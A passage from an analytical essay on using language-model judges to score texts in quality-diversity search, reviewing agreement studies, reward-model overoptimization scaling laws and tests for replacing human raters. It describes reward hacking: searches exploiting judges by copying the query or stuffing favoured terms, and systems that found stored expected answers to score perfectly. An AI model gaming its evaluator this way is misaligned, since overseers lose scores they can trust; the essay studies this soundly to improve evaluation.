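*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 items, each with three human annotations. The average kappa between people was 0.801. GPT-4.5 reached 0.806, and Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model about the size of QDAIF's judge, reached 0.798. *PRBench* (2025) also found that a model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, though agreement was lower overall. In that study, judges and experts decided whether answers to professional reasoning tasks met each item on a checklist. GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0.605 with the experts, compared with 0.589 between experts.

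Low agreement can also reflect a vague question. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) had legal experts and language models score simulated mediations. On the parties' satisfaction, the experts' kappa with each other was only 0.344, and the models' kappa with the experts ranged from 0.229 to 0.358. On litigation risk, the experts' kappa with each other was 0.613, and the models agreed with the experts about as well.

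The most favourable comparison for AI judges comes from *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), where experts compared pairs of research reports written by AI systems. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68 per cent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58 per cent of the time. There were just ten pairs, and the interval for the judge runs from 54 to 80 per cent, so the difference could be chance. Even a real difference wouldn't show that the judge has better judgement than an expert, because any judge that tracks common opinion will agree with individual experts more often than they agree with each other. If five experts split four to one, six of the ten possible pairs of experts agree, which is 60 per cent, but a judge that sides with the majority agrees with four of the five experts, or 80 per cent.

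AI feedback's tendency to reflect common opinion may be an advantage in a search, since common opinion is a reasonable target when the readers are unknown. It would be less useful to a writer with unusual taste.

Agreement is weaker when judges have to rank every option instead of just picking the best. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), language models repeated medical specialists' comparisons of AI answers. The models and specialists generally agreed on the best system, but their other rankings differed considerably. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8, and the models reported more extreme differences between systems than the specialists did. This matters for MAP-Elites, which has to choose between mediocre texts as well as excellent ones. Correlations are also moderate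 in creative writing, at 0.61 for lines of poetry and 0.53 for story completions in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025).

### Splitting a vague goal into requirements

A judge might be more reliable if it answered several narrow questions instead of one broad one. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search built on this idea. Its system, MADE, uses a language model in place of an oracle, which here means a program that measures quality objectively, such as a test of whether code runs.

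One model first turns the user's request into a list of k requirements. A second writes a few candidate solutions. The judge then marks each requirement as met (1) or not met (0), and the fitness score is the average:

g(v) = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_k) / k,

where v_i is the mark for requirement i. The better half of the candidates become parents, and the writing model revises them using the judge's written comments. QDAIF's generator, by contrast, works from examples alone. Removing the comments and passing on only the score lowered MADE's result on a chart-drawing task from 59.9 to 54.3 out of 100.

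For the spy story, the requirements might be that it contains a spy, contains a politician, has no stray title, doesn't repeat itself and has an interesting plot. A story that meets only the first four would score 0.8, and the marks would show that the plot was the problem. Separate marks are more useful than one answer to the whole list. But judging the plot is as subjective as before, and the plot counts no more than the title.

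Zhao and colleagues ran the search for three rounds with four candidates at a time. GPT-4.1-nano was the main writing model, and the stronger GPT-4o was the judge. They compared the results with the best of three existing programming systems on DevAI, and with a single attempt by the base model on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Measure | Comparison | MADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI | Build AI software | Requirements met, counting prerequisites | 39.9% | 61.9% |
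| InfoBench, hard set | Follow instructions with many constraints | Answers that meet every constraint | 72% | 95% |
| BigGen | Reasoning, planning and similar skills | Score from 1 to 5 | 4.28 | 4.90 |
| MatPlotBench | Write code that draws a chart | Similarity to a reference chart, 0 to 100 | 46.2 | 59.9 |

The gains are large, but evolution doesn't account for all of them. On DevAI the best first attempt already met 48.5 per cent of requirements, so the three rounds added about 13 points of the 22-point lead. The share of tasks solved completely fell from 3.64 to 1.82 per cent, while GPT-Pilot, an older system, solved 5.45 per cent. These percentages fit two, one and three tasks out of 55, so the fall may be chance. Still, programs can meet more requirements on average without more of them meeting every requirement.

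Zhao and colleagues report no comparison between the judge and human raters, and the judge also gives the final scores on BigGen and MatPlotBench. They tested its consistency by raising its randomness and by adding noise to the charts. Single ratings were still very consistent, with intraclass correlations of 0.895 and 0.933, where 1 means identical repeated ratings of the same chart. This answers the concern that the fitness score is too noisy to guide a search, but the judge could still make the same mistake each time. The example of the 1,000 stories suggests that this is the more serious problem.

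### When one model sets the task and marks the answer

Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, use a language model to choose the goals too. Their system evolves a population of small language models, mainly by merging existing ones, alongside a growing set of tasks. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, generates each task and a short program to mark the answers. For an arithmetic problem, the program calculates the solution. For an essay or a proof, it gets a yes-or-no judgement from the same model that generated the task.

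One of the published tasks is to write a position paper on genetic engineering with at least three peer-reviewed sources. The judge receives the instructions, the answer and a list of criteria, but cannot look anything up. An answer with three plausible but invented sources could therefore pass, and models that invent sources convincingly would have an advantage in the next generation.

The results suggest that such errors did not ruin the search. The researchers tested the evolved models on outside benchmarks with known answers, which played no part in selection. Groups of eight models solved about 3 per cent more questions on average than GPT-4o, counting a question as solved if any of the eight got it right. When each group had to give a single answer, it did about 7 per cent worse than GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues also asked three experts to check 47 of the invented tasks, and the experts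 rated 97.8 per cent as correct. But the experts did not check the judge's marks, and many of the tasks were marked by code instead of the judge, so it is hard to tell how much the judge contributed to the success.

### The circularity objection

The main objection to QDAIF's results is that the same judge guided the search and measured its success. Suppose the judge adds 0.1 to the fitness score of any story with a neat moral at the end, but readers don't care about morals. QDAIF will tend to collect such stories. In an archive of 20 bins, this could raise the QD score by up to 2 without making any story better. A method with fixed examples would get the same bonus only when a moral turned up by chance.

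Quality-Only had just as much opportunity to exploit the judge's fitness score, but it still fell well short of QDAIF. So a bias in that score can't easily explain QDAIF's whole lead, though it could explain part of the lead over the other three methods. QDAIF was also the only one of the five methods to use the judge's placement of texts in bins, and errors in that placement could make an archive look more varied than a reader would find it.

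Defenders can also point to the study's blind human ratings. Six people rated samples from the final archives without seeing the judge's scores, and by their ratings QDAIF matched or beat the four simpler methods at finding good texts of different kinds. The blinding was important because the raters were co-authors and selected colleagues. The samples were elites, the texts whose fitness scores were most likely to be inflated, so this was a fairly demanding test of the judge.

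## The case that search exploits the judge

A judge that agrees well with people on ordinary texts can still make a poor fitness function. Agreement studies measure how a judge does on typical texts, but a search keeps only the few with the highest scores. Some of those texts score highly because they are good, and others because the judge overrated them. The worry is that, as a search goes on, the archive fills with overrated texts, a form of reward hacking.

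### What selection does to a judge's errors

An illustrative calculation shows how this can happen. A QDAIF run with a one-dimensional archive produces 2,000 texts for 20 bins, an average of 100 candidates per bin. Suppose the judge's scores and the texts' quality are both normally distributed (a bell curve), with a correlation of 0.7, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. This judge would be better than those in the creative-writing comparisons above, whose correlations with people were 0.53 and 0.61.

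The bin keeps the candidate with the highest score. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The expected quality of that candidate is only

0.7 × 2.5 ≈ 1.8

standard deviations above the mean. The judge therefore overrates the winner by about 0.7 standard deviations, even though it doesn't overrate texts in general. But the winner is still a good text, since fewer than 4 in 100 candidates are better than 1.8. Random error makes the search less effective than its scores suggest, without making it useless.

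Systematic error does more damage. Suppose that 2 per cent of candidates have a flaw that the judge rewards, such as echoing the wording of the task. The chance that at least one of a bin's 100 candidates has the flaw is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

Suppose also that the flaw adds three standard deviations to a text's score and nothing to its quality.

| | No flaw | Flaw in 2% of candidates |
|---|---|---|
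| Correlation between score and quality over all texts | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Chance that the winner has the flaw | 0% | 73% |
| Expected quality of the winner, in standard deviations above the mean | 1.8 | 0.9 |

A researcher who compared the judge with readers on 50 random texts would expect to find one flawed text and might well attribute it to chance. Such texts hardly change the correlation between the judge and readers, but they halve the expected quality of the winner. A longer search also increases the risk. With ten candidates per bin, 18 per cent of bins would contain a flawed text, compared with 87 per cent with 100 candidates.

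The calculation treats the candidates as independent, but in QDAIF they are not. Because winning texts serve as examples, a flaw that starts in 2 per cent of candidates could soon appear in many more. Good qualities can spread this way too. Which spreads faster depends on how often each appears and how strongly the judge rewards it.

### When more selection stops helping

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in reward models, which are language models trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Developers use them to train chatbots. Collecting enough human preferences to trace a whole curve would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,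 on its preferences to serve as imperfect judges.

They then generated n answers to each prompt, kept the one that the small model scored highest and looked up the large model's score for it. This procedure, known as best-of-n sampling, is close to what happens inside one bin of an archive. The large model's score first rose with n and later fell, and the curve followed the formula

R = d(α − βd).

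R is the gain in the large model's score. The quantity d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the generator would normally write. It is the square root of a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n sampling is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The constant α sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β sets how fast exploitation of the small model reduces it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. The invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2 give the following figures.

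| Candidates (n) | Distance (d) | Gain (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 candidates gives a slightly worse answer than choosing from 100 and takes 600 times the compute. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 before testing it at up to 60,000, where its predictions held. They also found that exploitation did less damage when the reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons. Small models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing.

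For reinforcement learning, which trains the generator itself to raise its score, the researchers found a slightly different curve, R = d(α − β ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this curve also fits methods that train a generator directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. That study measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the answers. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

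MAP-Elites resembles both procedures. Each bin keeps the best of many candidates, as in best-of-n sampling, but the winners also influence what the generator writes next, as in reinforcement learning. The formulas therefore can't determine at which iteration a QDAIF run should stop, but they make it plausible that such a point exists.

It is less obvious why quality should fall instead of levelling off. Gao and colleagues consider a simple model in which the score is the sum of the true quality X and an independent error Z. The expected quality of a text with score s is then

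E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where E stands for the mean and Var for the variance, the square of the standard deviation. This is the rule behind the first winner in the example above. A correlation of 0.7 makes the fraction 0.7², or 0.49, so about half of every extra point of score is real quality. The formula holds when quality and error are both normal, and approximately when the error stays within narrow limits. In both cases a higher score always means higher expected quality. Since the measured curves turned downwards, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or that something else is also going on.

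The judge's errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are far more common than in a normal distribution. A text whose quality is five standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in 3.5 million. If the judge makes an error of that size once in every 1,000 texts, almost any text with such an extreme score will have it because of the error, and its quality will probably be close to average. Beyond a certain point, a higher score is then evidence of a mistake. The flaw in 2 per cent of candidates is a simplified case of this. Errors that are independent of quality can only bring the expected quality back to average, though. It falls below average only if whatever inflates the score also makes the text worse, as repetition would.

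Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and M is the number of comparisons available. K is the limit on the KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The gain in quality can then be no larger than

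σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, stronger selection cannot raise the limit set by the data, and it increases the risk of exploiting the judge. More data raises the limit slowly, by only about 41 per cent when going from 1,000 comparisons to a million with p = 0.5.

Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of three sizes, and found that it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. They liken reward optimisation to choosing among draws from a normal distribution with noisy feedback, as in the example of the 100 candidates. But a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences and served as the standard of quality, so this study, like Gao and colleagues', compares small models with a larger one. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, the measured quality will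 keep rising after readers stop seeing any improvement.

### Texts that copied the query

The early *Die Hard* experiment in the blog post *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* rewarded similarity to the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". At iteration 500, the elite in bin 19 of 20, near the positive end, was "This is review for the movie Die Hard." This sentence is very close to the rewarded phrase, but it is ungrammatical and gives no opinion of the film. The researchers called this a type of reward hacking.

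The QD score did not reveal the problem. In a version with 400 bins, QDAIF scored 136, against 42 for a baseline that optimised only fitness. Some of that lead may well come from better and more varied reviews, but a near-copy of the phrase adds to the score just as a real review does.

The appendix to *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* uses human ratings to document the same problem. The Opinions runs with embedding similarity used the query "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". Two people rated these five elites from the standard version, which started from hand-written seeds.

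| Bin | Text | Fitness score | Average human rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Some people criticize others for eating vegetables and plant-based diets." | 0.719 | 1.5 |
| 4 | "Opinion piece about not eating vegetables and plant-based foods." | 0.931 | 1.0 |
| 9 | "Random opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods." | 0.923 | 1.0 |
| 15 | "This opinion piece is good about eating more vegetables and plant-based foods." | 0.904 | 1.0 |
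| 19 | "Eating more vegetables and plant-based foods is fantastic." | 0.738 | 4.0 |

The three texts that scored above 0.90 are near-copies of the query, and both raters gave each of them the lowest possible rating. The only text that reads like a person's opinion scored 0.738 and received an average rating of 4.

The other three versions of the experiment gave similar results. Of the 20 texts rated, seven scored above 0.90, and both raters gave all seven a 1. The other 13 averaged 2.3. The correlation between fitness score and human rating is about −0.67, so choosing the text with the lower score would usually have been better. The raters saw only texts that had won their bins, after the search had had ample opportunity to exploit the measure. Embedding similarity could still be useful for ordinary texts, for example to tell a piece about vegetables from one about football.

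The sentiment scale was meant to measure diversity, but it also seems to have limited the effect of a weakness in the fitness function. All seven near-copies came from the middle bins, where a text can describe an opinion piece without taking sides. A text in the last bin had to be strongly positive, which usually meant expressing a view.

### How far a prompted judge avoids the problem

Defenders of AI feedback can fairly reply that embedding similarity is a much weaker measure than a prompted judge. The text most similar to a description of an opinion piece is the description itself, so copying the query was close to the best possible answer by that measure. A judge prompted to assess whether a text resembles someone explaining their tastes should be less likely to favour a bare title. Human ratings were higher in the runs that used the judge's questions, which supports this reply.

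The size of the improvement varied widely, however. It was smallest with the standard way of producing new texts and zero-shot initialisation, where the average rating rose only from 1.3 to 1.7. One elite from that run began with a plausible complaint about the smell and taste of vegetables, followed by the phrase "a random opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods" and the same complaint word for word. The judge gave it a fitness score of 0.993, but its human rating averaged 2.

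The announcement resembles the line that introduces each example in the generator's prompt, so it probably entered the search by accident. A text that makes the same point twice is still on topic, so the judge was unlikely to penalize it. This case is less clear-cut than the embedding experiment, since the judge may only have failed to filter out a fault that was there from the start. But the researchers suspected reward hacking here too, partly because the judge's highest scores no longer tracked human ratings.

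Comparing QDAIF with Fixed-Few-Shot, the baseline that always shows the generator the same three hand-written texts, helps separate the effect of the search from that of the judge. Both methods selected the text that the judge scored highest in each bin, but only QDAIF used the selected texts as examples for new ones.

| Task | Average human rating, Fixed-Few-Shot | Average human rating, QDAIF |
|---|---|---|
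| Opinions | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Stories, genre | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Stories, ending | 4.0 | 4.8 |

On Opinions, where the judge considers only the topic, building on the winners coincided with much lower ratings. On Stories, where the fitness question mentions flow, plot and repetition, it coincided with slightly higher ones. This pattern would be expected if a search improves the qualities covered by the fitness question and lets the others get worse. Each figure is based on only five texts and two raters, so the differences could be due to chance, especially on Stories. The gap on Opinions is harder to dismiss because both raters gave all five Fixed-Few-Shot texts full marks.

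The reply rules out the crudest form of reward hacking, in which the text copies the query. It doesn't show that a prompted judge is safe to optimise against, and the Opinions results suggest that this depends heavily on what the prompt leaves out.

### Essays revised for their own judge

A judge with a detailed marking scheme might be harder to exploit. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested such a judge and, unlike the scaling studies, collected human ratings after every round of revision.

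The experiment began with 23 personal essays from college applications. A language model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, served as both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge commented on the essay, marked it from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, and gave it an overall mark. The author then rewrote the essay in response. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, including the original.

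The researchers hired 23 annotators, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities, to mark the essays using the same marking scheme. Three annotators marked each version, and none saw two versions of the same essay, so they could not give credit for apparent improvement on the previous draft. A second copy of the judge also marked every version without seeing the earlier drafts and comments. Pan and colleagues call this copy the offline judge, and they call the one that guided the revisions the online judge.

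With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the human annotators gave the original essays similar marks. Over successive revisions, the judge's marks rose well above the annotators'. In the last round, the human marks fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of marks kept improving only for conventions. On the other criteria, the human marks either levelled off after the first revision or fell in the last few. GPT-4 also gave inflated marks, but the human marks rose in the later rounds, so its revisions seem to have improved the essays.

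In one published example, an essay about leading a school choral speaking team, the first rewrite changed many phrases but added almost no new information, and the judge raised its mark for details from 5 to 8. The second rewrite added two general sentences about trust and inspiration, and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. The next version repeated the same text, but the judge lowered its mark for details from 9 to 7, so some of the movement was inconsistency. The example has no human marks, but it is hard to see what in the first rewrite deserved three more points for details.

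The offline judge's marks stayed close to the human ones even with GPT-3.5, so using a language model as the judge can't by itself explain the problem. Pan and colleagues also varied how many previous rounds the author and the judge could see. The gap between the judge's marks and the annotators' was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that two copies of one model reading the same conversation come to misread the marking scheme in the same way.

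This is partly reassuring for QDAIF, whose judge sees each text alone, as the offline judge did. But the offline judge had no influence on the revisions, so nothing had pushed the essays towards its particular weaknesses. Its agreement with people shows that it was accurate when it wasn't guiding the revisions. The experiment didn't test whether it would have stayed accurate as the fitness function.

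The revision process also lacked selection, since the author always continued from the latest draft, even if an earlier one had a higher mark. MAP-Elites would have kept the draft with the highest mark, which would protect a good early draft if the marks were accurate. If the marks were inflated, it would tend to keep the overrated draft and use it as an example for later ones.

### Failures in working systems

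*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what happened when such loops ran for months in commercial use, on contract analysis, legal compliance checks and software quality reviews. In the main loop, one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions, and the system kept the changes that did not lower the score. A second loop improved the judge's instructions by comparing its scores with reference scores. Wahi sorts the failures into four classes.

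| Class | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | Tidy, well-named code never released the memory it used, which could crash the program | The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, and an expert gave it 1 |
| Faults in the test software | A rewrite deleted the judge's marking scheme, and the software filled in a 3 for every missing score | The average error improved from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the system chose the broken version |
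| Errors in the reference answers | A wrong label made a correct warning about missing tax clauses look like a mistake | The optimiser deleted the correct tax rules |
| Reward hacking | A rewrite filled every explanation with terms that the judge favoured | The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent |

The last of these is the closest to open-ended writing. The system's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change, so the whole gain came from wording. Nobody had given the optimiser the terms that raised the judge's scores, and using them broke no rule. A search for spy stories could exploit the judge in the same way if the judge gave higher scores to texts that mention suspense or secrets, whether or not anything suspenseful happens.

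In another kind of reward hacking, the systems under test found stored copies of the expected answers and submitted them. One system got a perfect score on a set of 47 contract cases this way, but scored 68.1 per cent once it had no access to the files. A perfect score can therefore be a reason for suspicion, though this kind of reward hacking matters less for creative writing because a story has no answer key to find.

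Wahi argues that a search accumulates a judge's errors rather than averaging them out. A judge that overrates tidy code gives a few wrong marks if someone uses it once, but when a loop uses the judge's marks to choose which changes survive, the errors build up in one direction. Wahi therefore wants fixed mechanical checks that can overrule the judge.

The evidence is a field report by one researcher, who cannot release the systems for others to examine. Most of the figures come from single runs, all the models belong to one family, and most of the test sets have fewer than 20 cases. Human experts scored only 15 of the 54 pieces of software, and a model adjusted to match them scored the rest. Two of the four classes also have little to do with the judge's quality, because faulty test software or a wrong label would mislead a search with any fitness function.

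The failures were not the usual outcome either. In a run on the largest test set, which had 100 contracts, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 on 19 held-back cases, without triggering any of the safeguards. This is good evidence that the system had not merely memorised its training cases. But a language model also judged the 19 held-back answers, so any wording that made the judge more likely to pass an answer in training could have had the same effect there.

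## The case for anchoring the score in human ratings

If a search tends to find whatever its judge overrates, someone outside the search has to notice, and for creative writing that means readers. Researchers can train a model on readers' choices and use it to score the text, or they can keep a prompted judge and check it against readers from time to time. Checking takes much less effort, but it only reveals a fault and doesn't correct it.

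### Learning from people what counts as different

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, used people's judgements to fit the axes of the archive, which describe how solutions differ. They left the fitness function unchanged.

A person sees three solutions and says whether the second or the third is more like the first, without having to explain how they are alike. The program describes each solution with a list of features, such as the 512 numbers that CLIP computes for an image. A set of learned weights then reduces this list to two numbers, which give the solution's position in the archive.

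Training adjusts the weights until distances in the archive match people's answers. For each answer, it tries to reduce the quantity

L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)).

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the positions of the three solutions, with z₂ the one that the person found more similar to the first. D is the distance between two positions, and m is a margin that the researchers choose. Suppose m is 0.5, D(z₁, z₂) is 0.6 and D(z₁, z₃) is 0.9. The order already matches the person's answer, but the gap of 0.3 is smaller than the margin, so L is 0.2 and training widens the gap. Once the gap reaches 0.5, L is zero and the answer has no further effect.

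The earliest solutions are random and mostly poor, and they may differ from one another in different ways than good solutions do. The program therefore updates the weights four times, at the start and after 10, 25 and 50 per cent of the iterations. Each time, it collects new judgements and restarts the search with the new axes. After the first round, the judgements are of solutions in the current archive, and the search restarts from those solutions. Ding and colleagues compared this with a version that collected the same number of judgements all at the start, and with a search that used the true measures of diversity.

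| Task and solutions counted | Judgements | QD score, all judgements at the start | QD score, four updates | QD score, true measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, all found during the run | 1,000 | 54.5 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Robot arm, final archive | 1,000 | 31.8 | 56.4 | 74.8 |
| Maze, all found during the run | 200 | 35.6 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| Maze, final archive | 200 | 23.7 | 22.5 | 42.7 |

Spreading the judgements over the run helped the search find more in both tasks, although it did not improve the final maze archive. With the robot arm, the updated version still did better when the researchers reversed 20 per cent of its answers and left the other version's answers perfect. But in both tasks a program, not people, answered the questions, using the true positions of the arm and the robot.

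People had a larger role in a third experiment, which used the image generator Stable Diffusion to search for varied images. The answers came from DreamSim, a model trained on human judgements of about 20,000 sets of three images. Ding and colleagues showed people the results for 100 prompts, with 50 evaluations per prompt. People preferred the varied set in 58.4 per cent of evaluations, against 31.9 per cent for a set with the highest fitness scores. They found the varied set more diverse in 66.7 per cent. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method, also combined with MAP-Elites, and reports that it produced solutions that were more diverse by human standards than those found using axes learned without feedback.

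### Learned axes and named axes

None of Ding and colleagues' experiments involved text, where QDAIF's approach of naming the axis in a prompt has obvious advantages. Naming an axis takes one sentence, and a writer who wants a tragic ending knows which bin to look in. With a learned axis, someone has to look at the results to work out what it represents. In one set of bear pictures, the bears got smaller along one axis and the landscape got greener along the other, though nobody had specified either quality.

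Naming an axis assumes that someone already knows which differences matter. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* gives the example of first-person and third-person narration, which a search arranged by genre would not deliberately explore. A badly chosen axis can also make the stories worse. When the researchers arranged them by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected what happened between the two characters. A person comparing three whole stories might well have noticed this.

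But comparing three stories takes longer than comparing three pictures, and one reader may judge by plot while another judges by tone. The learned axes would then blend the two. Researchers can still measure how well the axes predict judgements they held back from training. In the robot-arm task, this accuracy rose and fell with the QD score, so it can help show when the program has enough feedback.

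### A fitness score fitted to preferences

The same approach can supply the fitness score. Readers see two texts written for the same task and choose the better one, and a reward model learns a score r for each text such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores one point more than B, about 73 per cent of readers should prefer A. MAP-Elites could use r directly as its fitness score. This score has a clearer meaning than the judge's preference for "yes" over "no", because the difference between two scores predicts what share of readers will prefer each text.

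*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests fine-tuning the judge on human feedback, after finding that the judge's agreement with readers weakened at the top of the scale. But in the scaling study by Gao and colleagues, selection exploited small reward models even though they had been trained on preferences. A score fitted to human ratings starts closer to readers' judgement, but it remains a fixed target unless researchers keep collecting comparisons of the new texts the search finds.

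### Whose ratings

Readers also disagree, and an average can hide this. Suppose four readers all give one story a 3, while another story gets two 5s and two 1s. Both average 3, but only the second has readers who love it. A bland newcomer with an average of 3.5 would replace either story if it landed in the same bin. A reward model can also hide disagreement, because it learns equal scores for two texts when half the readers prefer each.

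An archive can serve different tastes if its axes separate them. Someone still has to decide whose ratings count in each bin, and the raters should probably differ between bins. Readers who dislike horror would mark down all the horror stories in a genre archive, and their ratings would be little help in identifying the best one.

Pooling readers' ratings can also hide a judge's failure to match some groups of readers. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) examined chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. Four language models were acceptable substitutes for a rater drawn from the whole pool. When the researchers separately tested 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one of the four was acceptable in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

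### Testing whether a judge may replace a reader

High agreement with readers doesn't by itself show that a judge can replace one, because it is unclear how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with individual annotators. They leave out one annotator at a time and test whether the judge or the omitted annotator is closer to the others. They recommend using at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

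In an invented example, readers A, B and C rate a story 4, 3 and 5, and the judge gives it a 3. The distance here is the root mean square difference from the remaining ratings.

| Reader left out | Remaining ratings | Judge's distance | Reader's distance | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (gave 4) | 3, 5 | 1.41 | 1.00 | Reader |
| B (gave 3) | 4, 5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | Tie |
| C (gave 5) | 4, 3 | 0.71 | 1.58 | Judge |

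Over n texts, let d be 1 when the reader is closer, −1 when the judge is closer and 0 for a tie. With d̄ as the mean of these values and s as their standard deviation, the statistic is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n).

The allowance ε accounts for a judge being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. A strongly negative t means the judge is better than the reader, or worse by less than the allowance. With 100 texts and an allowance of 0.15, the results might be as follows.

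| Reader left out | Judge closer | Reader closer | Tie | d̄ | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 24 | 42 | −0.10 | −3.29 | 0.0007 |
| B | 30 | 28 | 42 | −0.02 | −2.22 | 0.014 |
| C | 25 | 35 | 40 | 0.10 | −0.65 | 0.26 |

Testing the judge against several readers increases the risk of a chance success, so the procedure tightens the usual limit of 0.05. With three readers, the limits are about 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest. The judge therefore wins against A and B but not against C. It passes because its winning rate, 2/3, is at least 1/2.

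The result depends heavily on the allowance. At 0.1 the judge would win only against A and fail the test, and at 0 it would win against nobody. A pass means the judge is good enough for its price, not necessarily as good as a reader.

Agreement between people isn't an upper limit on how well a judge can agree with them, as with the five experts who split four to one. If the judge had given the story a 4, the average of the three ratings, it would have tied with A and been closer to the other two ratings than B or C was. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always predicts the annotators' average can never be further from the remaining annotators than the one left out. For labels such as "horror" and "romance", the same holds for a judge that always picks the majority choice.

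A judge can pass the test and still be useless as a fitness function. On one measure of summary quality, 89 per cent of the majority ratings were 5 out of 5, so a judge that gave every summary a 5 would pass on ties alone, even though it could not rank one text above another. Calderon and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to texts with rare ratings. They also describe a version of the test that compares ranks instead of scores. This suits QDAIF better, because the judge and the readers use different scales and MAP-Elites uses only the order of texts within a bin.

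The original test needs the same people to rate many of the same texts, but Omar and colleagues remove this requirement. They repeatedly draw three human ratings per text, replace one with the judge's and measure how much agreement changes. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. If the human panel's agreement is 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the mixed panel's must reliably stay above 0.34. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because in simulations even a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

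Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 35 per cent of the combinations, or 47 per cent with the best prompt for each. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, a sentiment task. None passed on persuasiveness, where human agreement was 0.31 and adding any judge lowered it to 0.18 or less. A judge might therefore be reliable for QDAIF's sentiment score but unreliable for its fitness score, so each score needs its own test.

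### Which texts people should rate

Both tests assume that the rated texts are typical of those the judge will score. In a search, those texts change over time because the judge's scores influence which candidates are kept. In the earlier example of a flaw that the judge rewards, a check of 50 ordinary candidates would find about one flawed text, while a check of the 20 final elites would find about 15.

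Having people rate only the final elites isn't enough to test the judge. Nearly all of the elites have high fitness scores, and even a good judge may correlate weakly with readers when the scores vary so little. A sample of elites also leaves out any good texts that the judge rejected. Adding bad texts can inflate the correlation, because a judge that can only tell stories from gibberish will still show a high correlation over the full range. It is safer to report agreement separately for low, middle and high scores.

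The sample also needs texts from every bin, since a judge may be accurate about very positive texts and wrong about neutral ones. For a 20-bin archive, 100 texts would allow five per bin: the current elite, its closest rejected rival, a text with a middling score, one with a low score and an elite from early in the run. The program would have to save rejected texts. Comparing the elite with its rival is especially useful because that comparison determines which text the algorithm keeps.

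Five texts are too few to establish whether the judge is reliable in a particular bin. Using 50 texts from each of the 20 bins would take 1,000, so it is more realistic to divide the archive into three regions and use 50 texts from each. Researchers who fit the score to some of the human ratings also need to hold others back, or they will be testing the score on the same texts they used to fit it.

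### What it costs to keep people involved

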